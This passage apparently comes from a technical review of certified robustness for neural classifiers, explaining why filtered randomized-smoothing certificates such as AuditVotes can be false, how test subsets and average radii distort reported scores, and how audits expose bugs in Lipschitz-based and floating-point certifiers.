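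The same numbers can be checked on a made-up review of 100 words. Each noisy copy shows one word, so there are 100 possible copies. The classifier is confident about only ten words, nine negative and one positive, and the filter discards the other 90 copies. "Negative" then has 90% of the surviving votes. An attacker can tie the vote by replacing four of the nine negative words with positive ones, and reverse it by replacing a fifth. Applying the masking bound to the 90% share would give a radius of 39, because under that bound changing d words moves at most d% of the votes.

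Counting all 100 copies gives the right radius. "Negative" leads 9% to 1%, and each change can take one percentage point from it and give one to "positive". After three changes it still leads 6% to 4%, so the radius is 3.

### Why the proof covers 9% and not 90%

The Gaussian proof by Cohen and colleagues is about a fixed region, the set of all possible noisy copies that the classifier gives a particular label. Changing the input moves the cloud of noisy copies but not the region. If the region holds a share s of the cloud, then after a move of length d it holds at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ).

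The copies that the filter keeps and the classifier labels "negative" also form a fixed region, provided that the filter applies the same rule to every copy. The limits therefore apply to the 9%. If the only other label has 1%, the leader is safe until its lower limit meets the other label's upper limit, which happens at

d = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.49σ.

The 90% share of survivors is 9% of all copies divided by the 10% that the filter keeps. This ratio is not the probability of any fixed region, because the share of copies kept can change as the input moves. Putting 90% and 10% into the formula anyway gives a radius of 1.28σ, more than two and a half times the valid one.

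Even if the share of copies kept stayed at 10%, the formula would be wrong, because dividing by 10% multiplies every change by ten. If the leader loses three percentage points of the vote across all copies, it loses 30 points among the copies kept.

None of this affects the prediction at a single input. Dividing every label's share by the same number doesn't change the labels' order, so the same label wins whether one counts only the copies that were kept or all of them. The error arises only when the certifier uses the vote at one input to draw conclusions about another.

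### A counterexample with one number

Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is a single number and the noise has strength 1. The classifier's confidence in label 1 at a noisy copy u is 9ᵘ/(1 + 9ᵘ), which is above 0.9 when u is greater than 1. Its confidence in label 0 is above 0.9 when u is less than −1. A filter that requires confidence above 0.9 therefore keeps only the copies below −1, which all have label 0, and those above 1, which all have label 1.

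| | Input −0.1 | Input 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with label 0 | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Kept, with label 1 | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| Discarded | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Label 0's share of survivors | 57.6% | 49.2% |

At −0.1, label 0 wins with 57.6% of the surviving votes, which the formula converts to a radius of 0.191. The arrangement is symmetric around zero, so the winning label changes there. The input 0.01 is within that radius, 0.11 from the original, but has label 1, so the certificate is false. With the shares of all copies, the formula gives half the difference between −0.9 and −1.1. This radius of 0.1 is exactly the distance to zero, where the label changes.

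The filter keeps almost the same share of copies at both inputs, so in this example label 0's vote drops mainly because of the division by that share. Without a filter, a move of 0.11 could reduce a vote of 57.6% to 53.2% at worst. With the filter, each label's share of all copies changes by less than three points, but dividing by 0.32 roughly triples these changes, and label 0's share of survivors falls by more than eight points.

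A stricter filter makes the error larger. Suppose it keeps only copies below −3 or above 3. At an input of −0.33, label 0 has about 90% of the surviving votes and the formula gives a radius of nearly 1.3, but the label still changes at zero, only 0.33 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for any share of the surviving votes between 50% and 100% for the leading label, some filter puts the label change arbitrarily close to the input. The surviving vote shares and the noise strength alone therefore aren't enough to certify any radius.

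### Filters that leave the formula valid

The ordinary formula holds for surviving votes if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the example above, a filter that kept only the unsure copies, those between −1 and 1, would meet this condition. Label 0 would then have 52.3% of the surviving votes at −0.1, and the formula would give a radius of 0.058, which is below the true distance of 0.1.

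A confidence filter instead removes the unsure copies between two labels and keeps the confident ones on either side, so a straight line from one side to the other usually passes through discarded copies. The formula can also fail without a gap. Khilji and colleagues found a false radius with a filter that keeps an unbroken L-shaped region, although the error was tiny. The formula certified a radius of about 0.0103, but the label changed after a move of 0.01.

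A certifier may also clean up every noisy copy or move it to the nearest permitted value. Like any filter that runs after the noise, this step counts as part of the classifier if it follows a fixed rule and discards no copies. CluCERT's grouping doesn't qualify, because it discards copies and depends on the whole batch.

### Counting the discarded copies

The general fix is to treat "discarded" as another outcome and keep those copies in the total. The filtered classifier's answers don't change, and the certifier doesn't have to rerun the model.

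Khilji and colleagues' procedure uses one batch of copies to guess the winning label and a fresh batch to estimate the shares. It computes a lower limit for the winner's share of the whole fresh batch. For the runner-up, it computes two upper limits and uses the smaller. The first comes from counting the runner-up's votes, and the second from subtracting the winner's share and the discarded share from 100%. For example, if the winner gets 9% and 90% of copies are discarded, at most 1% is left for all other labels. The limits allow for sampling error and share a single stated chance of failure.

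The subtraction comes from *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which studied systems that clean up noisy images before an existing classifier sees them. The classifier is often unsure about the cleaned images, so the researchers added a component that can reject individual copies, though the final majority vote always gives an answer. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Maag and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rejections were meant to improve the estimate of the runner-up's share.

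The limit for the runner-up matters because changing only the total would often leave no certificate. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains unless the winner's lower limit is above half of all copies. A winner with 9% could never pass that test, even if its rivals had almost no votes.

Whether a filter improves a valid certificate depends on how many of the winner's votes it removes. Suppose 80% of copies vote for label A and 20% for label B, which gives a radius of 0.84σ without a filter. If a filter cuts A to 45% of all copies and B to 5%, A's share of the surviving copies rises to 90%. The invalid formula then gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the valid radius falls to 0.76σ. If the filter cut A only to 75% and B still to 5%, the valid radius would rise to 1.16σ.

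Rejecting noisy copies can be worthwhile. Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that it considerably improves accuracy on unaltered images, especially with medium and strong noise, without reducing robustness.

A certifier can sometimes do better than this general repair by using the shape of the filter. Khilji and colleagues derived another formula for surviving votes, which is valid if, for every input, the kept copies vary no more in any direction than unfiltered noise would. They designed an image filter that meets this condition. It measures every noisy image along one fixed direction and keeps only those that fall in either of two narrow bands. The condition follows from the width of the bands, so it need not be estimated from a sample.

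They tested the filter on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The table shows how many images each method classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, special formula | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| Filter, all copies counted | 725 | 417 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 814 | 529 |

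The special formula recovers much of what the general repair loses, but removing the filter works better. The filter saves computation because the model doesn't classify the discarded copies. But when Khilji and colleagues limited the unfiltered method to the same number of model runs, it still certified 945 images at radius 0.2.

### Testing a released image model

Khilji and colleagues also looked for false certificates in AuditVotes, a method that Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed mainly for graphs and extended to images. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as research papers connected by citations, and the model assigns each item a category.

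Lai and Zhou (2024) had presented the idea earlier, in *Poster*. They explained that the strong noise needed for robustness makes existing smoothing methods less useful, and proposed two additions. One repairs each noisy graph by changing its links before it reaches the model. The other, which they call conditional smoothing, counts a vote only if the model is confident enough. They reasoned that noise produces many unreliable predictions, and that removing them makes the remaining votes more consistent. The remaining votes often do agree more, but it is a mistake to treat their agreement as if every copy had voted.

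In the extension to images, the theorem puts bounds on the label shares among the surviving copies into the Gaussian formula. The proof in the appendix, however, applies the Gaussian argument to copies that both survive the filter and receive a given label. The released code follows the theorem. It discards predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or less, replaces the number of copies drawn with the number that survived, and calculates the radius from the resulting share.

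Khilji and colleagues ran the released model on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and all 2,021 images of one version of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same categories. To estimate the shares, they drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image at noise strength 0.25. Every method used the same copies, and every image counted toward the score. The next table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly with a radius above the stated value.

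| Test set and method | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, survivors only (invalid) | 68.35% | 60.07% | 44.06% |
| CIFAR-10, all copies counted | 51.53% | 32.02% | 13.94% |
| CIFAR-10, no filter | 55.25% | 39.17% | 24.03% |
| CIFAR-10.1, survivors only (invalid) | 52.70% | 44.14% | 27.96% |
| CIFAR-10.1, all copies counted | 34.49% | 17.52% | 6.43% |
| CIFAR-10.1, no filter | 39.09% | 23.95% | 11.92% |

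At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the invalid formula makes the filter appear to score about 21 percentage points higher than ordinary smoothing. With a valid certificate, the filter scores about seven points lower, so an evaluator who relied on the invalid figures would choose the worse system.

The difference between 60.07% and 32.02% doesn't measure how many certificates are false, because some of the predictions behind it may hold at radius 0.5 even without a proof.

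The filter kept 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.67% to 76.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.02% to 63.19% on CIFAR-10.1. To check whether 0.9 was a bad threshold, Khilji and colleagues compared nine settings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the average certified accuracy at three radii. The best setting was no filter, and this held on the other 9,000 images. A model trained to work with a filter might give a different result.

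### Label changes inside the claimed radius

Lower scores alone don't show that any certificate is false, so Khilji and colleagues searched for counterexamples. They selected 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 by a fixed scrambling of the image numbers, so that neither the labels nor the model's outputs could influence the choice. The AuditVotes formula gave 107 of them a positive radius. For each of the 107, they ran an automated search for an altered image within that radius that would receive a different label.

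The search produced 12 candidate label changes. Because the majority vote is an estimate, some of these could have appeared by chance, so the researchers drew 250,000 new copies of each original image and 250,000 of its altered version. The new copies confirmed all 12 label changes, with at most a 0.1% chance of any error across all the tests. The alterations to the images were between 86% and 99% of a cautious new estimate of the claimed radius. Nine of the 12 images had the correct label before the attack.

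Those 12 certificates are false, but finding 12 in this group of 128 images doesn't show how common the problem is in general. The search may have missed other label changes, and the test covered only one model at one noise strength. When several altered images looked promising, the researchers kept the one with the clearest reversal, so smaller alterations may also have worked.

In a separate search on CIFAR-10, they chose candidates from images that received different labels with and without the filter. They tested six candidates further and confirmed label changes in four. These can't show how common the problem is either, but one illustrates it well. Out of a million noisy copies of the original image, the filter kept 52,295 votes for "horse" and 965 for "dog". After a change of size 0.458, it kept 7,182 votes for "horse" and 17,611 for "dog".

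The invalid formula gives this image a radius of at least 0.51, while counting all million copies gives about 0.18. If spread evenly over the image, the change that reversed the label would alter each pixel value by about two brightness steps out of 255. The share of copies surviving with either label also fell from 5.3% to 2.5%, a kind of change that the invalid formula does not account for.

The error may be more common in some other applications. Khilji and colleagues examined 448 states from simulated control tasks where the filter discards actions that aren't allowed. The regions were simple enough that they could calculate the location of the label change numerically instead of searching for it. The radius based on survivors went past the label change in all 448 states, while the radius based on all copies never did.

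### Whether the problem reaches graphs

The refutation covers only the Gaussian image code, and Khilji and colleagues say that it does not concern the separate graph certificate. AuditVotes is mainly meant for graphs, where the noise adds and removes links instead of shifting pixel values. The graph theorem starts with a lower limit on the winner's share of surviving votes and an upper limit on the runner-up's. According to the theorem, if the winner stays ahead in the worst case allowed by the noise, no attacker can change the prediction by adding and removing up to a stated number of links.

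However, the graph proof also leaves out the share of copies kept. This can produce a false certificate, as a small made-up case shows. Suppose the noise flips each link with 20% probability, removing it if present and adding it if absent. The filter keeps 20% of the copies that contain a particular link, and all of those kept vote for A. It keeps 10% of the copies without the link, and all of those kept vote for B. Noise elsewhere in the graph determines which copies the filter keeps.

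| | Link present in the original | Attacker removes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Kept votes for A | 16% | 4% |
| Kept votes for B | 2% | 8% |
| A's share of survivors | 88.9% | 33.3% |

Removing one link changes the answer to B, but a certifier that treats 88.9% as a share of all copies would wrongly guarantee A against one change. The removal reduces the share of copies with the link from 80% to 20% and raises the share without it from 20% to 80%. In the worst case, 80 points of A's vote come from copies with the link and shrink to 20, while the other 8.9 points come from copies without it and grow to 35.6. That leaves A with 55.6%, more than half the vote, so the certifier issues the guarantee. Counting all the copies correctly gives no certificate.

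The graph theorem therefore can't hold for every possible filter, and the certified scores with the confidence filter need recalculating. The example doesn't show that any published AuditVotes graph certificate is false, because real models and filters may behave better. The other addition, which repairs each noisy graph, doesn't have this problem as long as it applies one fixed rule to every copy and discards none.

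Lai and colleagues' paper predates the critique. A recalculation for graphs would need the number of copies drawn as well as the votes that survived. The worst-case calculation would then use votes as shares of all copies drawn. If the original runs recorded both, nobody would have to rerun the models.

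## How test subsets, exclusions and averages change the reported score

Even when every certificate is valid, the published score depends on which inputs the researchers tested, which of those they counted and how they combined the results. Computing time often determines which inputs they test. Jia and colleagues scored their film-review models on 1,000 reviews chosen at random from 25,000, and explained in a footnote that the attack was too slow to run on more. For those 1,000 reviews, the attack took over three hours and certification took five seconds, so certifying all 25,000 would have taken about two minutes.

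Certificates take much longer to compute for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and large language models. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first method for verifying them. For each position in a sentence, it calculates how far that word's vector can move before the proof fails. They averaged the results over ten random test sentences of at most 32 words, all of which the model had classified correctly. When the attacker could change two words, they lowered the limit to 16 words, which reduced the maximum number of position pairs to check from 496 to 120 per sentence.

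In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened that method and tested it on 140 tasks per model. On a six-layer model, their more precise version took about 16 minutes per task. At that rate, running one task for each of the 1,821 sentences in the film-review test set would take about 20 days.

The table compares these evaluations with others from earlier sections. The rows up to 2024 give historical context. When a score is a share of all examples, an input without a certificate counts as a failure and stays in the denominator.

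| Study | Year | Examples scored | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 2019 | 1,000 random film reviews; all 9,824 SNLI pairs | Share of all examples |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | A subset of the test images | Share of all examples |
| Shi and colleagues | 2020 | 10 random short sentences, all classified correctly | Average radius |
| Ye and colleagues | 2020 | 1,250 random film reviews; 6,500 random product reviews | Share of all examples |
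| Kumar and colleagues | 2023 | 520 harmful prompts for Llama 2; 120 for DistilBERT | Share of all examples |
| Huang and colleagues (CERT-ED) | 2024 | Five whole test sets of 2,378 to 25,000 texts | Accuracy and median radius |
| Wang and colleagues (CluCERT) | 2026 | 2,000 examples from each of three collections | Average radius |
| Khilji and colleagues | 2026 | Two whole test sets of 10,000 and 2,021 images | Share of all examples |
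| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | 140 tasks per model, each changing one word | Largest radius verified |

### Sampling error

A score measured on a random sample differs from the true score by chance. For a score p on n examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 examples, which gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. The margin would be 8.6 points with 100 examples and 0.5 with 25,000.

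Ye and colleagues reported 79.74% for the same method, using 1,250 reviews. The two reported scores differ by 5.5 points, while the margin of error for a difference between two such samples is about 3.5 points, so random variation in which reviews were sampled probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Ten sentences can be enough to compare two methods if the difference is large. On a one-layer model of Yelp reviews, Shi and colleagues verified an average distance of 0.483, while interval bound propagation verified 0.00031. No plausible sample would reverse that ranking. But a reader might take 0.483 as a measure of the model's robustness on Yelp reviews in general, and ten short sentences are weak evidence for that.

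The formula assumes independent examples. Each task in the 2026 transformer study is one position in a sentence, so if several tasks came from the same sentence, 140 tasks would carry less information than 140 tasks from separate sentences. The margin also leaves out random variation in training, since a second network trained the same way would score slightly differently.

### Selection bias

A larger sample doesn't correct for leaving out the harder examples. Suppose long reviews are harder to certify because the attacker has more words to change. Excluding them would raise the reported score, however many short reviews the researchers tested.

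| | Short reviews | Long reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Classified correctly | 360 | 480 | 840 |
| Classified correctly, with a certificate | 320 | 300 | 620 |

Certified accuracy is 62% on all reviews, 80% on short reviews only, and 73.8% (620 out of 840) on correctly classified reviews only. With both filters, it is 88.9% (320 out of 360). Collecting 25,000 reviews that pass both filters would shrink the margin of error to 0.4 points around 88.9%, but that margin would not account for the gap between 88.9% and the 62% score for ordinary reviews.

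Leaving out abstentions also raises the score. If the certifier abstains on 200 of the 1,000 reviews and the evaluator drops them, the score becomes 620 out of 800, or 77.5%. A certifier that abstained on all but its ten highest-confidence reviews could reach 100%.

A limit on text length can raise or lower the reported score, depending on the certification method. Long texts are usually harder to certify when an attacker may substitute every word that has a synonym. Under random deletion at a fixed rate, they can be easier to certify because more words survive. CERT-ED's median radius, for example, was larger on emails than on short news items.

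Keeping only correct answers is reasonable for measuring how many of a model's correct answers an attacker could overturn, but it makes comparisons between models misleading because each model is tested on its own set of examples. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 reviews correctly and certifies 540 of them. It scores 90% among its correct answers, against 73.8% for the first model, although it certifies 80 fewer reviews. The attack tests in the 2019 study of shared synonym codes had this problem.

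### Comparing methods on the same examples

When two methods run on the same examples, the difficulty of those examples largely cancels out. Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same 1,000 reviews, so the 0.8-point gap between them is exact for that sample. With separate samples, the gap would have had a margin of error of about 3.8 points. Certified accuracy could even have come out above accuracy under attack, which is impossible on a single set of reviews if the certificates are sound.

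Totals alone may not show which method is better. Ye and colleagues' method certified 81.16% of film reviews and the 2019 method certified 79.74%, a difference of about 18 reviews in 1,250. Ye and colleagues published only these totals, not the number of reviews on which the two methods' results differed. If the results differed on only 20 reviews and the new method certified 19 of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if they differed on 218 and the new method certified 118, chance could easily account for the gap.

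In their 2026 transformer study, Liu and colleagues plotted each task as a point, with the radius from the 2020 method on one axis and the radius from their own on the other. The plot shows that the slower, more precise version usually gives a larger radius, and they note the one task where it gave a smaller one.

Their description of the gains is less helpful because it gives the largest ones, up to 3.6 times the older radius on six-layer models. In a small extra test on a three-layer model, they fixed the radius and measured the improvement in the worst-case score, which averaged 0.46%. The two figures don't conflict because they measure different quantities, but only the average describes a typical task.

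CluCERT's grouping step raised the average radius on short film reviews from 1.51 words to 1.58, but a gain this small could be due to chance. If radii had a standard deviation of 1.5 words, an average over 2,000 reviews would have a margin of error of about 0.07 words, as large as the gain. Comparing the radii review by review could show whether the gain was real, but it would not fix the problems with CluCERT's proof.

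### How many false certificates a test set allows

Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, and these chances add up over a test set. Ye and colleagues accepted a 1% chance per review, which allows up to 12.5 false certificates on average in 1,250 reviews. Huang and colleagues accepted 5% for CERT-ED, which allows up to 1,250 false certificates on average over the 25,000 IMDB reviews, or five percentage points of certified accuracy. The 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used would allow 25. Interval bound propagation involves no sampling, so its certificates don't carry this chance of error.

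Testing more reviews doesn't reduce this allowance as a share of the total. On the full IMDB test set, CERT-ED's allowance is about ten times the sampling margin, so a reader who looked only at the margin would overestimate how certain the score is.

The number of false certificates is probably far below 1,250. The 5% is the chance that the noisy copies cause the certifier to overstate the winner's lead. CERT-ED rounds its radii down to whole words, so a slight overstatement usually leaves the radius unchanged. Even if the radius is larger than the proof supports, there may be no text within it that changes the prediction.

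An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that every certificate in the set is valid can divide the 5% by 25,000 and allow each review a 0.0002% chance of failure. With CERT-ED's 4,000 noisy copies, this stricter allowance reduces the lower limit on the winner's share by only about another two percentage points when the vote is close, and by much less when it is nearly unanimous. In a two-class test with 90% deletion, a unanimous vote keeps its radius of 6.

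### The average certified radius

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 to see how much researchers rely on the average certified radius. Ten of the papers customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

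They also proved that a constant classifier, which beat a better one in their two-class example, can exceed any average radius given enough noisy copies of each input. When all N copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/N), where α is the accepted chance of error. This bound approaches 1 as N grows, so the radius grows without limit.

However, the certified radius grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. With α at 0.1%, 100,000 copies support a radius of 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so the constant classifier is right on a tenth of the images, and at σ = 1 with 100,000 copies its average certified radius would be about 0.38. Ordinary training on noisy images reaches 0.534, so the theorem has no practical effect on the ranking for that test.

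The average radius is easier to inflate in text classification, because many of its tests have only two categories. With 90% deletion, CERT-ED's largest possible radius is 6. A constant classifier would get that radius on every IMDB review and classify about half of them correctly, for an average of 3.0. That is higher than the 2.35 that CERT-ED averaged at this rate, and higher than AdaptDel's 2.86. As with the median radius, reporting accuracy alongside the average would make a constant classifier easy to spot.

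The average certified radius also rises when a model improves on inputs that were already easy. At σ = 1, raising the correct class's share of predictions on noisy copies of an image from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to that image's radius. Raising the share from zero to 76% adds about the same, although only this second change turns a wrong answer into a right one.

To test whether this bias could explain progress in the field, Sun and colleagues built a training method that exploits it. They first trained the model on noisy images in the ordinary way, then discarded the training images that it still often misclassified under noise. They also trained more often on images with large radii, and searched for noise that would make the model misclassify easy images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest average.

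| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

The full method has the highest average radius, but its accuracy is 9.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training. The two are level at radius 0.5, and the full method is better at larger radii. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain in average radius over ordinary training.

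On its own, discarding hard training images raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 at every reported radius above 0, for example from 50.0% to 53.7% at radius 0.5. Accuracy at radius 0 was almost unchanged, at 81.2% compared with 81.3% without discarding. Any harm would fall on test images that the model already got wrong. If the correct answer's vote share on such an image drops from 40% to 10%, neither certified accuracy nor the average radius changes. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in earlier methods, which left the correct answer with a vote share close to zero on more images than ordinary training did. They give the example of a face-recognition model that scores well but never learns some difficult faces.

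The average radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a method that is better at every radius always has a higher average. Using the average also avoids having to pick one radius, which a researcher might choose to suit the result. Sun and colleagues themselves accept that the field has made real progress, since newer methods certify more images at large radii. However, very different curves can have the same area. In the table, ordinary training is the better choice for small expected changes and the full method for large ones.

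### Reporting practices that guard against these problems

When certificates take little compute, researchers can certify the whole test set and use a random sample only for the attacks, which need more compute. In their evaluation of CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues computed certificates for every test text and ran attacks on 1,000 chosen at random.

If certificates take a lot of computation, choosing the test subset by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results prevents evaluators from picking inputs that improve the score. The rule could be to take every 25th review, or to draw inputs at random and publish the list. Khilji and colleagues used such a rule in their search for false certificates. The account of Liu and colleagues' experiments gives the number of tasks but not how they picked the sentences.

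Researchers who can't test many long texts can test a smaller number and weight the results instead of excluding long texts. In the invented example, an evaluator might test 100 short and 100 long reviews, and certify 80 of the short ones and 50 of the long ones. Short reviews make up 40% of the collection, so the estimate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. This matches the score for the full collection and takes a fifth of the work.

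Some scores give the share of certified examples among only those the model classifies correctly. Multiplying that share by the model's accuracy on all the tested examples, unaltered, gives the certified accuracy. If the model classifies 84% of the examples correctly and 73.8% of those have certificates, its certified accuracy is 0.84 × 0.738, or about 62%.

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average radius with the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, using whatever noise strength works best for that radius. This matches how someone would use the method if they knew what size of change to expect. However, the noise strength should be chosen on separate development data, because choosing the best of many settings on the test set favors those that scored well by chance. If ten settings all had a true certified accuracy of 74% and independent errors, the best score on 1,000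 examples would be about two points too high. Testing all the settings on the same examples reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers who use different numbers of noisy copies publish the distribution of vote shares, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 copies per input. If, at every vote share from 50% to 100%, one model has more inputs above that share than another model does, it is better however many copies a later user uses. Publishing the shares for each input, including the runner-up's, would be even more useful, because readers could recalculate the radii without running the model again if someone found a mistake in the formula, as with the shortcut in the 2021 RanMASK paper.

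## Audits that try to refute a certificate

Readers can use published vote shares to correct a known mistake in a formula, but finding an unknown mistake takes an audit, in which someone tries to change a prediction that was certified not to change. An exact certificate covers every input in a stated region, so one input there with a different prediction proves it false. A search that finds no such input does not prove the certificate correct, because it tries only some of the inputs.

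Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that attacks can miss errors known to exist. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked each network from 1,000 starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, and added a second set of attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of the planted errors. In the two networks they examined closely, these errors lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the region an attack had to find was tiny.

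Zhou and colleagues gave the networks to four verifiers, programs that try to prove that a prediction holds throughout a region. Three of them certified regions that contained a planted error. Two of those three used the same library, which relied on a mistaken assumption about how averaging layers work. The library's developers then fixed the mistake.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls 18 test samples "definitively sound" because its attack found nothing harmful up to a limit of five pixels. The failed attacks are consistent with sound certificates but can't establish soundness, as these planted errors show.

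The rules of an annual competition for verifiers reflect this asymmetry. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Earlier competitions let counterexamples break the stated input limits by a small amount, so one program could correctly certify a region while another reported a counterexample just outside it. The 2026 rules required counterexamples to meet the input limits exactly.

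A counterexample can be valid without being a realistic attack. One of the competition's benchmarks converts sentences and their rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, then tests the claim that a network gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing those lists. Any point in the box where the network gives a different answer refutes the claim, even if no sentence produces that point.

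### When the prediction is a vote

With randomized smoothing, the auditor must estimate the prediction from a sample. Suppose the classifier gives a new label to 510 of 1,000 noisy copies of an altered review and the old label to the other 490. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true majority may not have changed. If 250,000 copies also give 51%, the margin of error is 0.2 points and the change is almost certain. The auditor needs similar confidence about the original input's label, which is why the refutation of 12 AuditVotes certificates relied on new noisy copies of both images in each pair.

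Smoothing allows some false certificates, so an auditor can refute a whole method only by showing that they occur more often than its stated rate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that need less computation but have a higher stated rate, so refuting its claim would take more counterexamples. At a stated rate of 10%, its method certifies slightly more ImageNet images than standard smoothing does.

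### What an attack within the rules cannot find

The attack in the 2019 film-review study would have exposed a false certificate if it had fooled the model on a certified review. But the attack used the same substitution list as the certificates, so it could not show that the list was too short.

Model B, which relied on the director's name in "dull film by Varga", passes any attack of this kind. An auditor allowed to go outside the list can write "quiet film by a newcomer", which flips the answer if the new words have no weight in the model. The flip shows that the certificate depends on a restriction a real attacker could ignore, but it doesn't refute the certificate, which never covered changes to the name. The auditor would also have to check with readers that the new text is still negative.

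When a prompt has been shortened, the auditor has to change the original text and run the shortening step again, because an attack that starts from the shortened text doesn't test that step.

### A certifier that accepted ties

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) audits a certifier that Klas Leino and colleagues published in 2021. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the leading score is ahead by 3 and the constant is 5, an input change of size 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the prediction stays the same.

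When looking for the closest rival, the code excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's, rather than only the winning class. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the prediction against changes of any size. This is wrong because the slightest change can break a tie.

An attacker who knows the model's weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on models for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Ordinary inputs should almost never produce exact ties, so the bug would hardly affect test-set results, and an audit limited to test images would probably miss it.

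A separate bug made the Lipschitz constant too small. To estimate how much each layer can stretch its input, the code repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights and rescaled it. It added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before each rescaling to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights were tiny, this addition could exceed the length, making the estimate shrink with every step.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The certifier then marked 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true share is at most about 13%.

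Brau and colleagues also point out a weakness that would remain if the bug were fixed. The estimate approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs that a program meets its specification. The new certifier approaches the constant from above and calculates with exact fractions. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at size 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old code, so the bugs had not noticeably inflated that model's score. The drawback is that computing the constants for the colour-photograph model took 19 hours, although each prediction then took only about eight milliseconds to certify.

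### Certificates that fail when a computer rounds

The Dafny proof assumes that the classifier, too, uses exact arithmetic, but real classifiers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding could make the new certifier's guarantees false. A certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant usually understates the safe radius, and this margin might have been enough to cover the rounding errors.

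Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of the three unaltered models from the 2025 study, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among images with ordinary pixel values found none.

Murray then biased the models to magnify the rounding errors. In the digit model, he added one million to every value leaving the last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the additions and subtractions almost cancel. But the models' 32-bit numbers are spaced 0.0625 apart near one million, so adding one million to 0.02 gives exactly one million, and subtracting one million then leaves zero. The biased digit model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier's assessment of it did not change.

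| Deliberately biased model | Certified size of change | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Colour photographs | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some counterexamples. The certificates are correct for an idealised network that calculates exactly, but false for the one that runs on a computer. The practical danger seems small for an unaltered model. It is greater for someone who downloads a model from a stranger and relies on its certificates.

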